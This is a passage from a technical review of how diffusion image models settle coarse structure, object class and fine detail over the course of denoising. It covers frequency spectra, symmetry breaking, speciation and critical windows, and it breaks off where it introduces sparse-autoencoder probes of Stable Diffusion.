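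In *DCTdiff*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the forward process adds the same expected power at every frequency, so under the power law it overwhelms high frequencies first. The result also holds for the cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses. The theorem describes how noise corrupts images, so applying it to a trained network requires a further inference. That inference is fairly safe for an accurate denoiser, which can't recover a wave that the noisy image leaves undetermined.

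### How strict the order is

Dieleman points out that the relation between noise level and frequency holds only on average over many images. The sequence is therefore less strict than the name "autoregression" suggests. A photograph of a brick wall, for example, may have more power at the frequency of the brick pattern than at some lower frequencies, so the pattern can emerge before they do.

The cut-off is also soft. Consider a denoiser that treats each frequency separately and simply scales it down according to how noisy it is. The share of a wave's power that the best such denoiser recovers is

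$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_t(f)}{1+\mathrm{SNR}_t(f)}$$

In the example above, this is 80% at half the cut-off frequency, 50% at the cut-off, and 20% at twice the cut-off. Neighbouring frequency bands therefore form largely at the same time, whereas a language model finishes one word before starting the next.

This simple denoiser uses only the average power at each frequency and no information about objects, yet it would still recover broad waves before fine ones. So a diffusion model settling coarse structure first isn't evidence that it plans a scene. A trained network can do better because it can also use relations between frequencies, such as the tendency of an edge to affect many of them at once. But *Spectrum Matching* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that low frequencies keep an advantage however good the denoiser is. With $\beta = 2$, the best possible denoiser recovers at least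 as much power at the cut-off as at any frequency more than about 1.4 times higher.

They also measured a trained model that works directly on 256×256 pixels. Frequencies below about 26 cycles across the picture make up 3.2% of all the waves but accounted for 95% of the network's reduction in error relative to always predicting the class's average image. Those frequencies also contain about 91% of the variation within a class, so this concentration mostly reflects the power law. *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the coarse-to-fine order in small pixel models by measuring information band by band.

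The order depends on the data. Noise hides the weakest frequencies first, and in images those are the highest. Dieleman found that the average spectrum of speech and music recordings has a peak at around 300 to 400 Hz, so noise added to a waveform doesn't hide frequencies from highest to lowest. When Dieleman turned the recordings into spectrograms, which plot frequency against time as a picture, the power law reappeared.

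Engineers have begun to use the moving cut-off to save computation. *Show the Signal, Hide the Noise* (2026) argues that pixel models waste capacity on frequencies still buried in noise, and uses the cut-off to separate these from the frequencies that carry signal. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) starts each run at low resolution and raises it as generation proceeds.

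### Outline before detail in a Gaussian model

Frequencies are only one way to divide an image. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (Wang and Vastola, 2023) derives a more general rule by assuming that images follow a single multivariate Gaussian distribution. Such a distribution has a mean image and a set of independent directions in which images vary, each with its own variance $\lambda$. In a collection of faces, one direction might correspond to head angle and another to hair texture.

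For this distribution, Wang and Vastola solved the whole path from noise to image exactly. A feature appears in the clean-image estimate at around the time when

$$\sigma_t = \alpha_t\sqrt{\lambda}$$

which is the point where its signal and the noise have equal variance. Features therefore emerge in order of decreasing variance. Suppose that $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$, as in many older models. A feature with a variance of 100 emerges when the image weight $\alpha_t$ is only about 0.1, and one with a variance of 0.01 emerges when the weight is about 0.995. The frequency rule is a special case in which the directions are waves and $\lambda$ is their power.

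The same solution gives the effect of disturbing the noisy image partway through. A nudge along a direction with variance $\lambda$ changes the finished image by the size of the nudge times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t^2 + \lambda\alpha_t^2}}$$

At the start, this factor is about 10 for the feature with variance 100 and about 0.1 for the one with variance 0.01. By the end, it is 1 for both. Early disturbances therefore mostly change the layout, which fits the experiment in which Ho and colleagues denoised the same noisy face several times.

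The coarse-to-fine order is hard to see in the noisy image. Wang and Vastola found that a simple cross-fade from the starting noise to the finished picture accounts for 97.5% of the variance along Stable Diffusion's trajectories, so the noisy image looks like a complete picture being uncovered. The order is easier to see in the clean-image estimate.

The Gaussian solution describes trained models accurately only in the initial phase of generation. A single Gaussian has one centre and varies smoothly around it, so it cannot represent a choice between separate alternatives, such as a dog facing left or right. Every feature emerges gradually in this theory, but some features emerge abruptly in trained models.

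### Generating all frequencies at the same rate

If the order comes from the mismatch between the two spectra, it should disappear when the noise has the same spectrum as the images. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested this. They measured the variance $C(f)$ of each frequency across the training images and gave the noise at that frequency the same variance. The SNR becomes

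$$\frac{\alpha_t^2\,C(f)}{\sigma_t^2\,C(f)} = \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

which is the same for every frequency. They call this process EqualSNR. It is equivalent to rescaling every frequency of the images to the same power and then adding white noise. The network was an ordinary U-Net that still worked on pixels.

With standard noise, the coarse part of an image formed early and the fine part only at the very end, but with EqualSNR both formed together.

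To compare picture quality, Falck and colleagues matched standard noise and EqualSNR so that both had the same SNR, averaged over all frequencies, at every step. In one pairing they started from the usual schedule for standard noise and adjusted EqualSNR to match, and in the other they started from an EqualSNR schedule and adjusted the standard noise. The table gives the FID, where lower is better, after 50 and 1,000 sampling steps.

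| Noise and schedule | CIFAR-10 (32×32): 50 steps | 1,000 steps | CelebA (64×64): 50 steps | 1,000 steps | LSUN Church (128×128): 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.6 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 23.2 |
| EqualSNR, adjusted to match | 16.0 | 15.7 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Standard, adjusted to match | 16.6 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| EqualSNR | 15.4 | 13.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 24.1 |

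In the first pairing (the top two rows), EqualSNR does at least as well as standard noise in every comparison. In the second, standard noise is clearly better on CelebA and LSUN Church at 1,000 steps, but EqualSNR is far better on LSUN Church at 50 steps.

Neither pairing is neutral, because a few low frequencies dominate the average SNR. Suppose an image had two frequencies, with powers of 100 and 1. With equal weights on image and noise, standard noise gives them SNRs of 100 and 1, which average 50.5. The matched EqualSNR process gives both an SNR of 50.5, so the low frequency is noisier than under standard noise and the high one is much cleaner. A fairer comparison pairs each kind of noise with its better schedule. At 1,000 steps, the two are then almost level on CIFAR-10 (13.6 for EqualSNR against 13.9 for standard noise) and on churches (19.8 against 20.1), but standard noise is ahead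 on faces (6.6 against 8.6 for EqualSNR). Falck and colleagues describe EqualSNR as "on par", which is about right overall but generous for faces.

FID is not very sensitive to fine detail, so a separate test covered the high frequencies. A simple classifier was trained to tell generated images from real ones using only two numbers, the parameters of a curve fitted to each image's spectrum in the highest 5%, 15% or 25% of frequencies. It was right 62% to 65% of the time with standard noise, depending on the width of the band, and about 52% of the time with EqualSNR, where guessing gives 50%. The two kinds of noise did similarly well on low frequencies.

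Falck and colleagues attribute the weakness of standard noise to the size of the sampler's steps. White noise overwhelms the high frequencies within a few steps, so the reverse process has to rebuild them in a few large jumps. The original sampler draws each jump from a bell curve, which is accurate only when the added noise is small compared with the signal. For example, if a value of either −1 or 1 receives noise with a standard deviation of 2, the distribution of the original value given the noisy one has two peaks, which a single bell curve can't fit. This explanation is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from EqualSNR's change to the training loss. EqualSNR divides the squared error at each frequency by that frequency's variance, so errors in fine detail count for much more.

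The advantage was clearest on artificial images made almost entirely of fine detail. Each had 46 to 50 white pixels scattered at random on a black 32×32 background. EqualSNR produced about the right number of white pixels, while the standard model produced too many.

The low-to-high order in ordinary diffusion models therefore comes from adding white noise to images whose power falls with frequency, and a model can generate images without that order, at least at sizes up to 128×128. Falck and colleagues also defined a process that generates high frequencies first, but it failed in numerous experiments. They think this suggests that the low-to-high order matters, though they note that they can't prove the reverse order is unlearnable. The failure may be partly numerical. In the example with powers of 100 and 1, swapping the two SNRs requires noise powers of 100 and 0.01, a much wider range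 than the image's own. EqualSNR suggests that removing the order does little harm, but reversing it could still be harmful.

These measurements cover frequencies, not layout. Even when all frequencies emerge at the same rate, a network might still determine where objects go before their texture, for instance by combining weak evidence from many waves to locate an object.

### Why frequency is not meaning

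"Low frequencies first" only partly matches "layout first, then objects, then details", because dividing an image by spatial frequency is different from dividing it by scene content.

A sharp outline contains high frequencies. In a picture whose left half is black and right half is white, the boundary consists of waves with 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on cycles, with amplitudes proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and a crisp edge needs all of them. In the worked example, only waves of up to about 11 cycles are visible at $t=0.9$, so the boundary would be blurred over roughly 20 pixels of a 512-pixel picture. The rough position of a large object is therefore available early, but its exact contour, which is also part of the layout, comes later. This is compatible with the early success of Chen and colleagues' salient-object probes, which had to locate the main object but could score well with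 an imprecise edge.

Small features can be important. A distant bird may be the subject of the picture but visible only at high frequencies, while a smooth change in brightness across an empty wall is low-frequency and gives little information about what is in the room. Identifying an object can depend on either low or high frequencies. Overall shape may be enough to tell a giraffe from a car, but telling a leopard from a jaguar requires the pattern of the coat.

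Power also leaves out phase, the position of each wave's light stripes. Phase largely determines where the edges and objects in a picture are. Scrambling the phase of a street photograph makes the street unrecognizable, even though the power at every frequency stays the same. The power law can therefore predict roughly when a band of frequencies will emerge, but not what those frequencies will depict.

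### The spectra of latent codes

Most of the systems in this report add noise to a compressed code instead of to pixels, so the noise hides the code's frequencies. The slope of the code's spectrum determines how far apart its frequencies emerge. A 64×64 code holds waves of 1 to 32 cycles. If its power falls as $f^{-2}$, the broadest waves emerge at a ratio of noise weight to signal weight 32 times as high as the finest waves do. If it falls as $f^{-1}$, the difference is less than sixfold. With a flat spectrum, all frequencies would emerge together, as they do in EqualSNR.

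*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* found that power falls rapidly with frequency in the codes of modern image and video models. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) compared each step's estimate of the clean code with the finished code in each frequency band, and found that low frequencies settled early while high frequencies were complete only at the very end.

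But a low frequency in the code need not correspond to a low frequency in the picture, because the autoencoder is nonlinear and its usual training does not require the two to match. Ning and colleagues' *Spectrum Matching* cites earlier findings that the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder have unusually strong high frequencies, and that high-frequency parts of a code can hold coarse information about the image. Some of the picture's broad structure could therefore depend on parts of the code that emerge late in generation.

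To try to restore the match, Ning and colleagues removed the same high frequencies from the image and its code, and trained the decoder to produce the blurred image from the blurred code. On 256×256 faces, diffusion models trained on the resulting codes reached an FID of 4.4, compared with 6.6 for the standard autoencoder. Adjusting only the slope of the code's spectrum gave 5.9, and doing both gave 4.5. On ImageNet, fine-tuning an existing autoencoder in this way improved the FID of a large model from 1.98 to 1.66.

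This suggests that it helps when coarse parts of the code describe coarse parts of the picture. The result doesn't contradict Falck and colleagues, since an arrangement can help without being necessary. The procedure also made the codes visibly smoother, which might make them easier to learn for reasons unrelated to the order of generation. For any particular latent model, the noise schedule and the spectrum of the code aren't enough to predict when the picture's coarse and fine features form, so researchers have to decode the intermediate estimates and measure the timing directly.

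## Sudden commitments during denoising: symmetry breaking and critical windows

Wang and Vastola's Gaussian theory leaves out choices such as whether a dog faces left or right, but a successful run has to end with one direction. The order of frequencies roughly indicates when there is enough signal to make this choice, but it doesn't describe the choice itself.

### Two possible pictures

The simplest dataset with a choice has "images" that are single numbers, equal to $+m$ or $-m$ equally often. After noising, each possibility becomes a bell curve:

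$$p_t(x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\alpha_t m)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x+\alpha_t m)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

The clean-image estimate is the average of $+m$ and $-m$, weighted by how likely each is given $x$. This works out to $m\tanh(\alpha_t m x/\sigma_t^2)$, which is 0 at $x=0$ and approaches $\pm m$ on either side. Tweedie's formula then gives the score, and since $\tanh u \approx u$ for small $u$, the score near zero is

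$$\frac{\alpha_t m \tanh(\alpha_t m x/\sigma_t^2) - x}{\sigma_t^2} \;\approx\; \frac{x}{\sigma_t^2}\left(\frac{\alpha_t^2 m^2}{\sigma_t^2} - 1\right)$$

When $\alpha_t m < \sigma_t$, the bracket is negative, so the score points back towards zero and the density has a single peak there. When $\alpha_t m > \sigma_t$, the score points away from zero, where the density now dips between two peaks. The peak splits when $\alpha_t m = \sigma_t$.

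Much of the theory uses the schedule $\alpha_t = e^{-t}$ and $\sigma_t^2 = 1-e^{-2t}$. The condition then becomes $m^2 e^{-2t} = 1 - e^{-2t}$, so the split is at

$$t = \tfrac12 \ln(1+m^2)$$

For $m=3$ this is $\tfrac12\ln 10 \approx 1.15$. Generation runs from large $t$ down to 0, so the noisy values form one group until $t$ falls to 1.15 and two groups after that.

Suppose we add 0.1 to $x$ partway through a run of a sampler that keeps adding fresh noise. Given $x$, the chance of ending at $+m$ is $1/(1+e^{-2\alpha_t m x/\sigma_t^2})$. The table shows how much adding 0.1 raises this chance on average, for $m=3$.

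| Time of the push | Added chance of ending at +3 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.15 (the split) | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 |

Early in the run, the noise from later steps mostly outweighs the push. Late in the run, nearly every value is well inside one group, and a push of 0.1 is too small to move it to the other. The push matters most around the split, though its effect rises and falls gradually.

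The early part of this pattern depends on the fresh noise. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, a path in this example never crosses zero on its own, so the sign of the starting noise determines the outcome. A push changes the result only if it carries $x$ across zero, which happens in about 4% of runs at $t=3$ and in under 3% at the split.

### Symmetry breaking and late starts

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) compares this split to a cooling magnet, which settles on one direction even though the laws of physics favour none. The rules are the same for $+m$ and $-m$, but each run ends at only one of them.

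They placed the critical point where the sampler's average movement stops returning $x$ to zero. This comes slightly earlier in generation than the split in the density, because the reverse process also stretches $x$ to undo the earlier shrinking. For data at $\pm1$, their critical image weight is 0.644, while the density splits at 0.707. For $m=3$ on the schedule above, their critical time is 1.45 and the density splits at 1.15. The timing of even the simplest possible choice therefore depends on the definition used. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (Lu and Tang, 2026) contrasts the same two kinds of definition, one based on the sampler's movement and one on the curvature of the log-density.

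Raya and Ambrogioni looked for a critical point in trained models by skipping the early steps of generation. They gave pure noise to models trained on digits, faces and small photographs, starting at a later timestep than usual. Image quality hardly changed as they moved the start later, until the start passed a threshold and quality fell sharply.

They then started sampling from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the noised training images, instead of from pure noise, and found the best starting time by trial. With five DDIM steps, this improved the FID from 44.6 to 26.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5 to 22.1 on 64×64 faces. The ordinary five-step sampler also produced too many white faces, according to face-analysis software, and the late start restored some of the variety.

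These results are useful for fast sampling, but a late start is a poor test of symmetry breaking. Even if the data followed a single Gaussian, with no alternatives to choose between, pure noise would be a good substitute for noisy data only early in denoising. The threshold shows when the data's structure begins to matter, whether or not that structure includes separate alternatives.

A more direct test measured the model's probability landscape along a curve between two generated images. The landscape had one valley (a region of high probability) at high noise and two at low noise, and the split came considerably later than the drop in picture quality. Raya and Ambrogioni suggest that different choices happen at different times. But the test's curve passes through superpositions of the two images, which are improbable even when a series of realistic images connects the endpoints, such as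 a dog turning its head. Two valleys along that curve therefore don't prove that the two images were separate options.

### Speciation and collapse

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, made the timing into something one can predict from a dataset. They call the commitment to a class speciation. Suppose two classes differ mainly along one direction, and let $\Lambda$ be the variance of the data along it. Noising shrinks this variance to $\Lambda e^{-2t}$, while the variance of the noise approaches 1. Speciation happens when the two are about equal:

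$$\Lambda e^{-2t_S} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t_S = \tfrac12\ln\Lambda$$

In the two-point example $\Lambda = m^2 = 9$, which gives $t_S = 1.10$, close to the exact split at 1.15.

Biroli and colleagues tested the formula by cloning. They trained a separate model on each of five small two-class datasets. With each model, they ran generation down to time $t$, copied the noisy image, and finished the two copies with independent noise. They then used a classifier to check whether both copies had ended in the same class. Copies made very early should match half the time, and copies made late should always match.

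| Dataset | Numbers per image | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| MNIST digits | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 |

With time divided by the predicted $t_S$, the five curves looked very similar and rose around the predicted point. This is impressive for a formula that uses one number from the data and nothing from the network. But the classes were easy to tell apart (the ImageNet pair was pandas and seashores), and the theory assumes that the strongest direction of variation separates them. In a collection with a thousand classes, the strongest direction could just as well be overall brightness.

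In the two-point case, speciation is somewhat more sudden than the ordinary fading in of a Gaussian feature, which involves no choice between alternatives. The chance that both clones agree is 77.5% at the split, roughly the value Biroli and colleagues use to mark $t_S$. That chance rises from 55% to 95% over a 30-fold increase in the SNR, while the share of the variance that the clean-image estimate recovers rises from 10% to 90%. For a Gaussian feature, the same rise in recovered variance takes an 81-fold increase.

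The factor of 30 doesn't shrink for larger images, either. In the theory, as the dimension $d$ grows, $t_S$ grows like $\tfrac12\ln d$, while the climb still takes about 1.7 units of time. The climb therefore becomes a true jump only relative to $t_S$, and only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. At the values of $t_S$ in the table, which range from 0.56 to 2.05, the climb is gradual.

The same climb can look gradual or sudden depending on how time is measured. On the flow-matching schedule, it lasts from $t=0.90$ to $t=0.62$ when $m=3$, which is more than a quarter of the run. When $m=100$, it lasts only from $t=0.997$ to $t=0.982$. For large images with big differences between classes, generation can therefore commit to a class within a tiny part of the schedule, even though the SNR still has to rise 30-fold.

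Collapse comes later. Biroli and colleagues assume a network that has learned the exact score of its finite training set. Such a network must eventually return one of its training images. At high noise, the clouds of noisy versions around the $n$ training images overlap and together cover the same region as noisy versions of new images would. As the noise falls, the clouds separate, and from the collapse time on the run heads for the image at the centre of its cloud. For two Gaussian clusters with variance $\sigma^2$, the collapse time is

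$$t_C = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{n^{2/d}-1}\right)$$

The exponent $2/d$ makes collapse very hard to avoid by adding data. With $\sigma=1$ and 32×32 colour images, delaying it to $t=0.1$ would take about $10^{1139}$ training examples. Photographs are far more structured than these clusters, and real networks learn a smoother score than the exact one, which lets them produce new images. To see collapse, Biroli and colleagues had to train on only 200 images for LSUN and 2,000 for ImageNet. Both clones then ended on the same training image if they were copied late enough, and this began at about the time predicted by a more general version of the criterion.

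### Bounds for more than two groups

A real dataset has groups within groups, such as brown cats within cats. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, proved bounds for this case. In their set-up, one takes a picture of a brown cat, adds noise for a time $t$, and then denoises it. Two times matter:

- $T_{\text{lower}}$ is the first time at which noisy brown cats are nearly indistinguishable from noisy cats in general. Formally, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$ (it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap).
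- $T_{\text{upper}}$ is the last time at which every kind of cat is still almost perfectly distinguishable from every kind of non-cat, with a distance of at least $1-\varepsilon^2/2$ for each pair.

If $t$ lies between them, the result is close to a random cat, because the process keeps "cat" but loses "brown". Li and Chen call this whole interval a "critical window", although it is a plateau between two commitments. The narrow ranges in which "cat" and then "brown" become fixed lie around its ends.

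Up to smaller terms, $T_{\text{lower}}$ is at most the logarithm of the largest distance from a brown cat to any other cat, and $T_{\text{upper}}$ is at least the logarithm of the smallest distance from a cat to a non-cat. If those distances are 10 and 1,000, the plateau lasts about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of time. For nested clusters of Gaussians, Li and Chen combine such results to show that a run settles first on a broad group, then on successively narrower ones.

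The proof assumes an exact score, continuous time and a mixture of $K$ components, each with a single, sufficiently sharp peak. It also assumes technical conditions on smoothness and on how far samples spread. For general components, the distance estimates require gaps of order $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ between cats and non-cats, where $\sigma$ is the width of a component. Li and Chen drop this requirement for Gaussians with a similar spread in every direction.

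Li and Chen suggest that photographs fit the theory if each component is the small neighbourhood of one image. That would make $K$ enormous, and their error bound multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $K^2$. The guarantee is therefore weak unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and a tiny $\varepsilon$ narrows the interval between the two times. So the theorem explains why plateaus should exist when groups are well separated, but it can't locate them for a real image model. Li, Karan and Chen continued this line of theory in 2025 with *Blink of an Eye*, which covers feature localisation in generative models more generally.

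### When parts make up the whole

Clusters don't capture the important fact that different objects in pictures can share parts. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied artificial data built from a grammar, like a sentence. A class label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into a few more, and so on down to the visible data. By analogy, a leopard has a head and paws, the head has eyes and ears, and those are made of edges.

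In one version there are 32 symbols, and each expands into a pair by one of 8 rules. After ten levels, a single label becomes a string of 1,024 symbols. The rules use only 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, and each of those comes from only one symbol. An allowed pair therefore identifies the symbol that produced it, and any other pair reveals an error.

The best possible denoiser can be calculated exactly for such data. It passes probabilities up the tree from the noisy symbols to the label and back down again. Let $p$ be its average belief in the correct symbol at one level. With $v$ symbols, $r$ rules per symbol, $s$ children per symbol and $f = r/v^{s-1}$, the belief one level up is approximately

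$$p' = \frac{p^s + f\,\frac{r-1}{rv-1}\,(1-p^s)}{p^s + f\,(1-p^s)}$$

Here $f=0.25$. If the denoiser gives each correct bottom symbol a probability of 0.35, repeating the formula ten times gives the correct label a probability of 0.97. Starting from 0.25 instead gives 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 labels. Each level corrects some of the errors from the level below if the starting probability is above a threshold of about 0.29, and adds more errors if it is under that. A threshold like this exists only when $sf<1$, so that few enough combinations are legal.

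This change is sharper than any that two clusters can produce, because each extra level steepens it, and with infinitely many levels it becomes a jump. With three levels instead of ten, the same starting beliefs lead to 0.47 and 0.18. Nobody knows how many such levels a photograph has, or whether a tree describes a photograph well.

The chance that each bottom symbol survives noising and denoising falls smoothly as the noise increases, with no threshold. Beyond the point where the label changes, some of the original symbols remain as parts of an example of another class.

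Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an ImageNet diffusion model trained without class labels. In their "forward-backward experiments", they partly noised photographs and then denoised them. With little noise, only details changed. Above a certain noise level, the class changed too, but parts of the original seemed to survive. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

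To measure this, they passed 10,000 originals and their regenerated versions through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. Similarity in the final layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply when they added noise up to about the midpoint of the 1,000-step schedule. Similarity in the first layers, which respond to simple local features, fell smoothly and was higher than in the final layer after the class had changed. The curves cross in the same way in the hierarchical model.

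These results seem to conflict with the frequency account, in which noise destroys fine detail first, and Sclocchi and colleagues disagree with Ho and colleagues' remark that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. But low-level features aren't necessarily high-frequency. A patch of colour or the rounded shape of a headlight is simple and fairly broad, and a classifier's first layers respond to colour as well as to edges. Some of the similarity that survives in those layers could therefore come from low frequencies that the noise never hid. The experiment shows convincingly that class and simpler features change at different rates, but it is weaker evidence that the surviving features are parts in a hierarchy.

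One way to test for a hierarchy in the data is to check which parts of the picture change together. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that the cluster theories, which don't consider hierarchical data, don't predict correlated regions that grow as the transition approaches. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that experiments on images and text confirmed the phase transition that the hierarchical theory predicts. But growing correlations wouldn't prove that the data is hierarchical, because 2026 work found that they can also arise another way.

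### Choices that spread across a picture

*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) starts its explanation from the network instead of the data. A convolutional network applies the same local rule everywhere, so it can't easily move toward one particular stored image. The patterns it can amplify are waves across the picture. Low-frequency waves become unstable first, and small chance differences between regions grow into large coherent patches.

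Ambrogioni worked this out for black-and-white images made of 5×5 patches, most of them all black or all white. As generation passed the predicted critical noise level, the restoring force on low-frequency waves nearly vanished, and black and white areas began to form. The correlated regions grew rapidly even though the data had no hierarchy. With an exact score for two stored patterns, which lacks the local rule, the restoring force didn't weaken in this way. Growing correlations can therefore come from local processing alone.

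A network trained on small pictures of clothes and a large ImageNet model called EDM2 showed similar signs of weakening. Ambrogioni then tested whether the moment matters by applying classifier-free guidance in a brief pulse. In each of 10 classes, 40 images received the pulse at the estimated critical noise level, and another 40 received an equally strong one at a random level. According to a separate classifier, the images pulsed at the critical level matched the requested class better in almost every case.

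The random pulses were a weak baseline because Ambrogioni drew their noise levels uniformly, which puts most of them at very high noise. Pulses at regular intervals along the schedule would show whether the critical level is the best one. Ambrogioni calls the observed changes finite cross-overs, not true phase transitions, and notes that latent diffusion models may behave differently because they have weaker spatial regularity.

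Entropy can measure commitment regardless of how the network processes space. In the two-point example, the class has one bit of entropy at the start of generation. At the split, the noisy value provides 0.49 bits of information about the class, so about half the uncertainty remains. Handke, Stančević and colleagues apply this idea to class speciation in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026).

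### Interventions by time window

Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, describe choices geometrically. At low noise, the score points roughly towards the nearest clean image. Some noisy images are equally near to two or more clean ones, and the set of such points is a projection caustic. In the two-point example it is simply $x=0$. If the squared distances to two candidates are $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the candidates are otherwise equal, the first one's weight in the score is

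$$w_1 = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\dfrac{S_1-S_2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The weight changes smoothly, but as $\sigma$ falls, the band in which it changes gets thinner. A noisy image crossing the band late in generation sees its direction of movement turn abruptly. Sakamoto and Sakamoto therefore describe the transitions as sharp reorganisations and not literal discontinuities.

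Their detector nudges the noisy image and measures how much the direction of the next update changes. In a CIFAR-10 model, they also disturbed five runs at different times and compared the finished pictures with the undisturbed ones. The detector's signal had an average correlation of 0.93 with the size of the change in the finished pictures. However, five runs is a small sample, and a high correlation is easier to get when both curves vary smoothly over time, as these do.

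A second experiment used classifier guidance to try to turn pictures into aeroplanes. This method moves the noisy image in a direction that raises a classifier's probability for the target class.

| When they applied guidance | Guided steps | Share classified as aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4% |
| Throughout | 250 | 100% |
| Timesteps 30 to 70, where the detector's signal was high | 10 | 96% |
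| Timesteps 180 to 220 | 11 | 4% |

Ten well-placed steps had nearly the same effect as 250, while eleven badly placed steps had no effect. Each row covers only 25 images, but a difference of 24 to 1 is too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the model chooses the class in this window. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the SNR rises from about 17 at timestep 70 to about 83 at timestep 30, so the image is already almost clean. Biroli and colleagues' formula puts speciation for two CIFAR classes at an SNR of about 0.06, hundreds of times lower. Telling ten classes apart takes more signal than telling two apart, but hardly hundreds of times more. Guiding a nearly clean image may also change a classifier's output more than a person's judgment. Comparing many windows across the schedule, with people judging the images, would settle this.

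The results were weaker in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Over 30 runs, the detector ranked the windows fairly well by how much a disturbance changed the pixels (a rank correlation of 0.89 in the expected direction), but less well by visible change (0.58). For one of the six prompts, the relation with visible change was reversed. In one example, a picture of a dog in front of Mount Fuji, disturbances in an early range of steps made the picture look cartoonish and those in a slightly later range made it look cinematic, but the dog stayed in the same place.

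Sakamoto and Sakamoto also switched prompts at the point where the detector's signal rose fastest. Switching from a golden retriever prompt to a volcano prompt produced a retriever with lava-like features, and the reverse order produced a volcano with dog-like features. The first prompt had evidently fixed the main subject by then. But a single switching time can't show whether this happened just before the switch or much earlier. Determining that would require switching at many different steps.

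## When layout, object identity and detail are settled in trained models

Switching prompts at every step would show when a new prompt stops changing the main subject. It wouldn't show when the subject became visible, or when a probe could first have predicted it. Researchers who call a feature "settled" may mean any of four things:

1. A readout of the activations predicts the feature in the finished image.
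2. The feature is visible in the clean-image estimate.
3. The feature stays the same if the sampler redraws all the later noise.
4. Interventions can no longer change the feature.

In the two-point example from the previous section, different measures of whether the outcome is settled give different results. The "images" are either +3 or −3, and the noisy values split into two groups at $t=1.15$. Earlier in the run, at $t=2$, the best guess of the final value is right 66% of the time, and the clean-image estimate has moved, on average, only 15% of the way from the midpoint to the final value. Two copies of the same noisy value, finished with independent noise, agree 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a deterministic sampler, the sign of the noisy value already determines the outcome, but a large enough push could still reverse it at this or any later time. A claim that interventions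 can no longer change something therefore has to specify which interventions.

### Boundaries from 2020 to 2022

Ho and colleagues finished the same noisy face several times, drawing new noise for the remaining steps each time. They also measured how much of a picture's information comes at the very end of generation. Treating their CIFAR-10 model as a compression method, they needed 1.78 bits per color value to reproduce a picture to within an average error of 0.95 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and another 1.97 bits to reproduce it exactly. More than half of the information therefore describes differences that nobody can see.

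In *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022) added varying amounts of noise to photographs and had a trained model denoise them. Below a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the results shared only coarse features with the original, such as its colour scheme. Between 0.01 and 1 they shared recognisable content, and above 1 they looked identical to the original. Choi and colleagues named these ranges the coarse, content and clean-up stages.

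They then put less weight on the clean-up stage in training, dividing the usual loss weight by $(1+\mathrm{SNR})^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5 or 1. FID improved from 7.86 to 6.92 on faces and from 9.60 to 6.95 on birds. This fits the idea that the last stage adds little that matters visually, although FID would barely have changed if the models had lost very fine detail.

*eDiff-I* (2022) switched the prompt partway through denoising. A switch in the last 7% of denoising left the output the same, and one in the first 40% changed it completely, so the prompt stops affecting the output somewhere between 40% and 93% of the way through. A late switch may have no effect because the noisy image already determines the output, or because the network has stopped using the prompt, in which case some other intervention could still work. The timing probably also depends on the model and on how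 different the prompts are, since Shin and colleagues' FLUX pictures kept much of their composition when the prompt changed after 20% of the steps.

### Reading and moving objects at three stages

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested both reading and intervening in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

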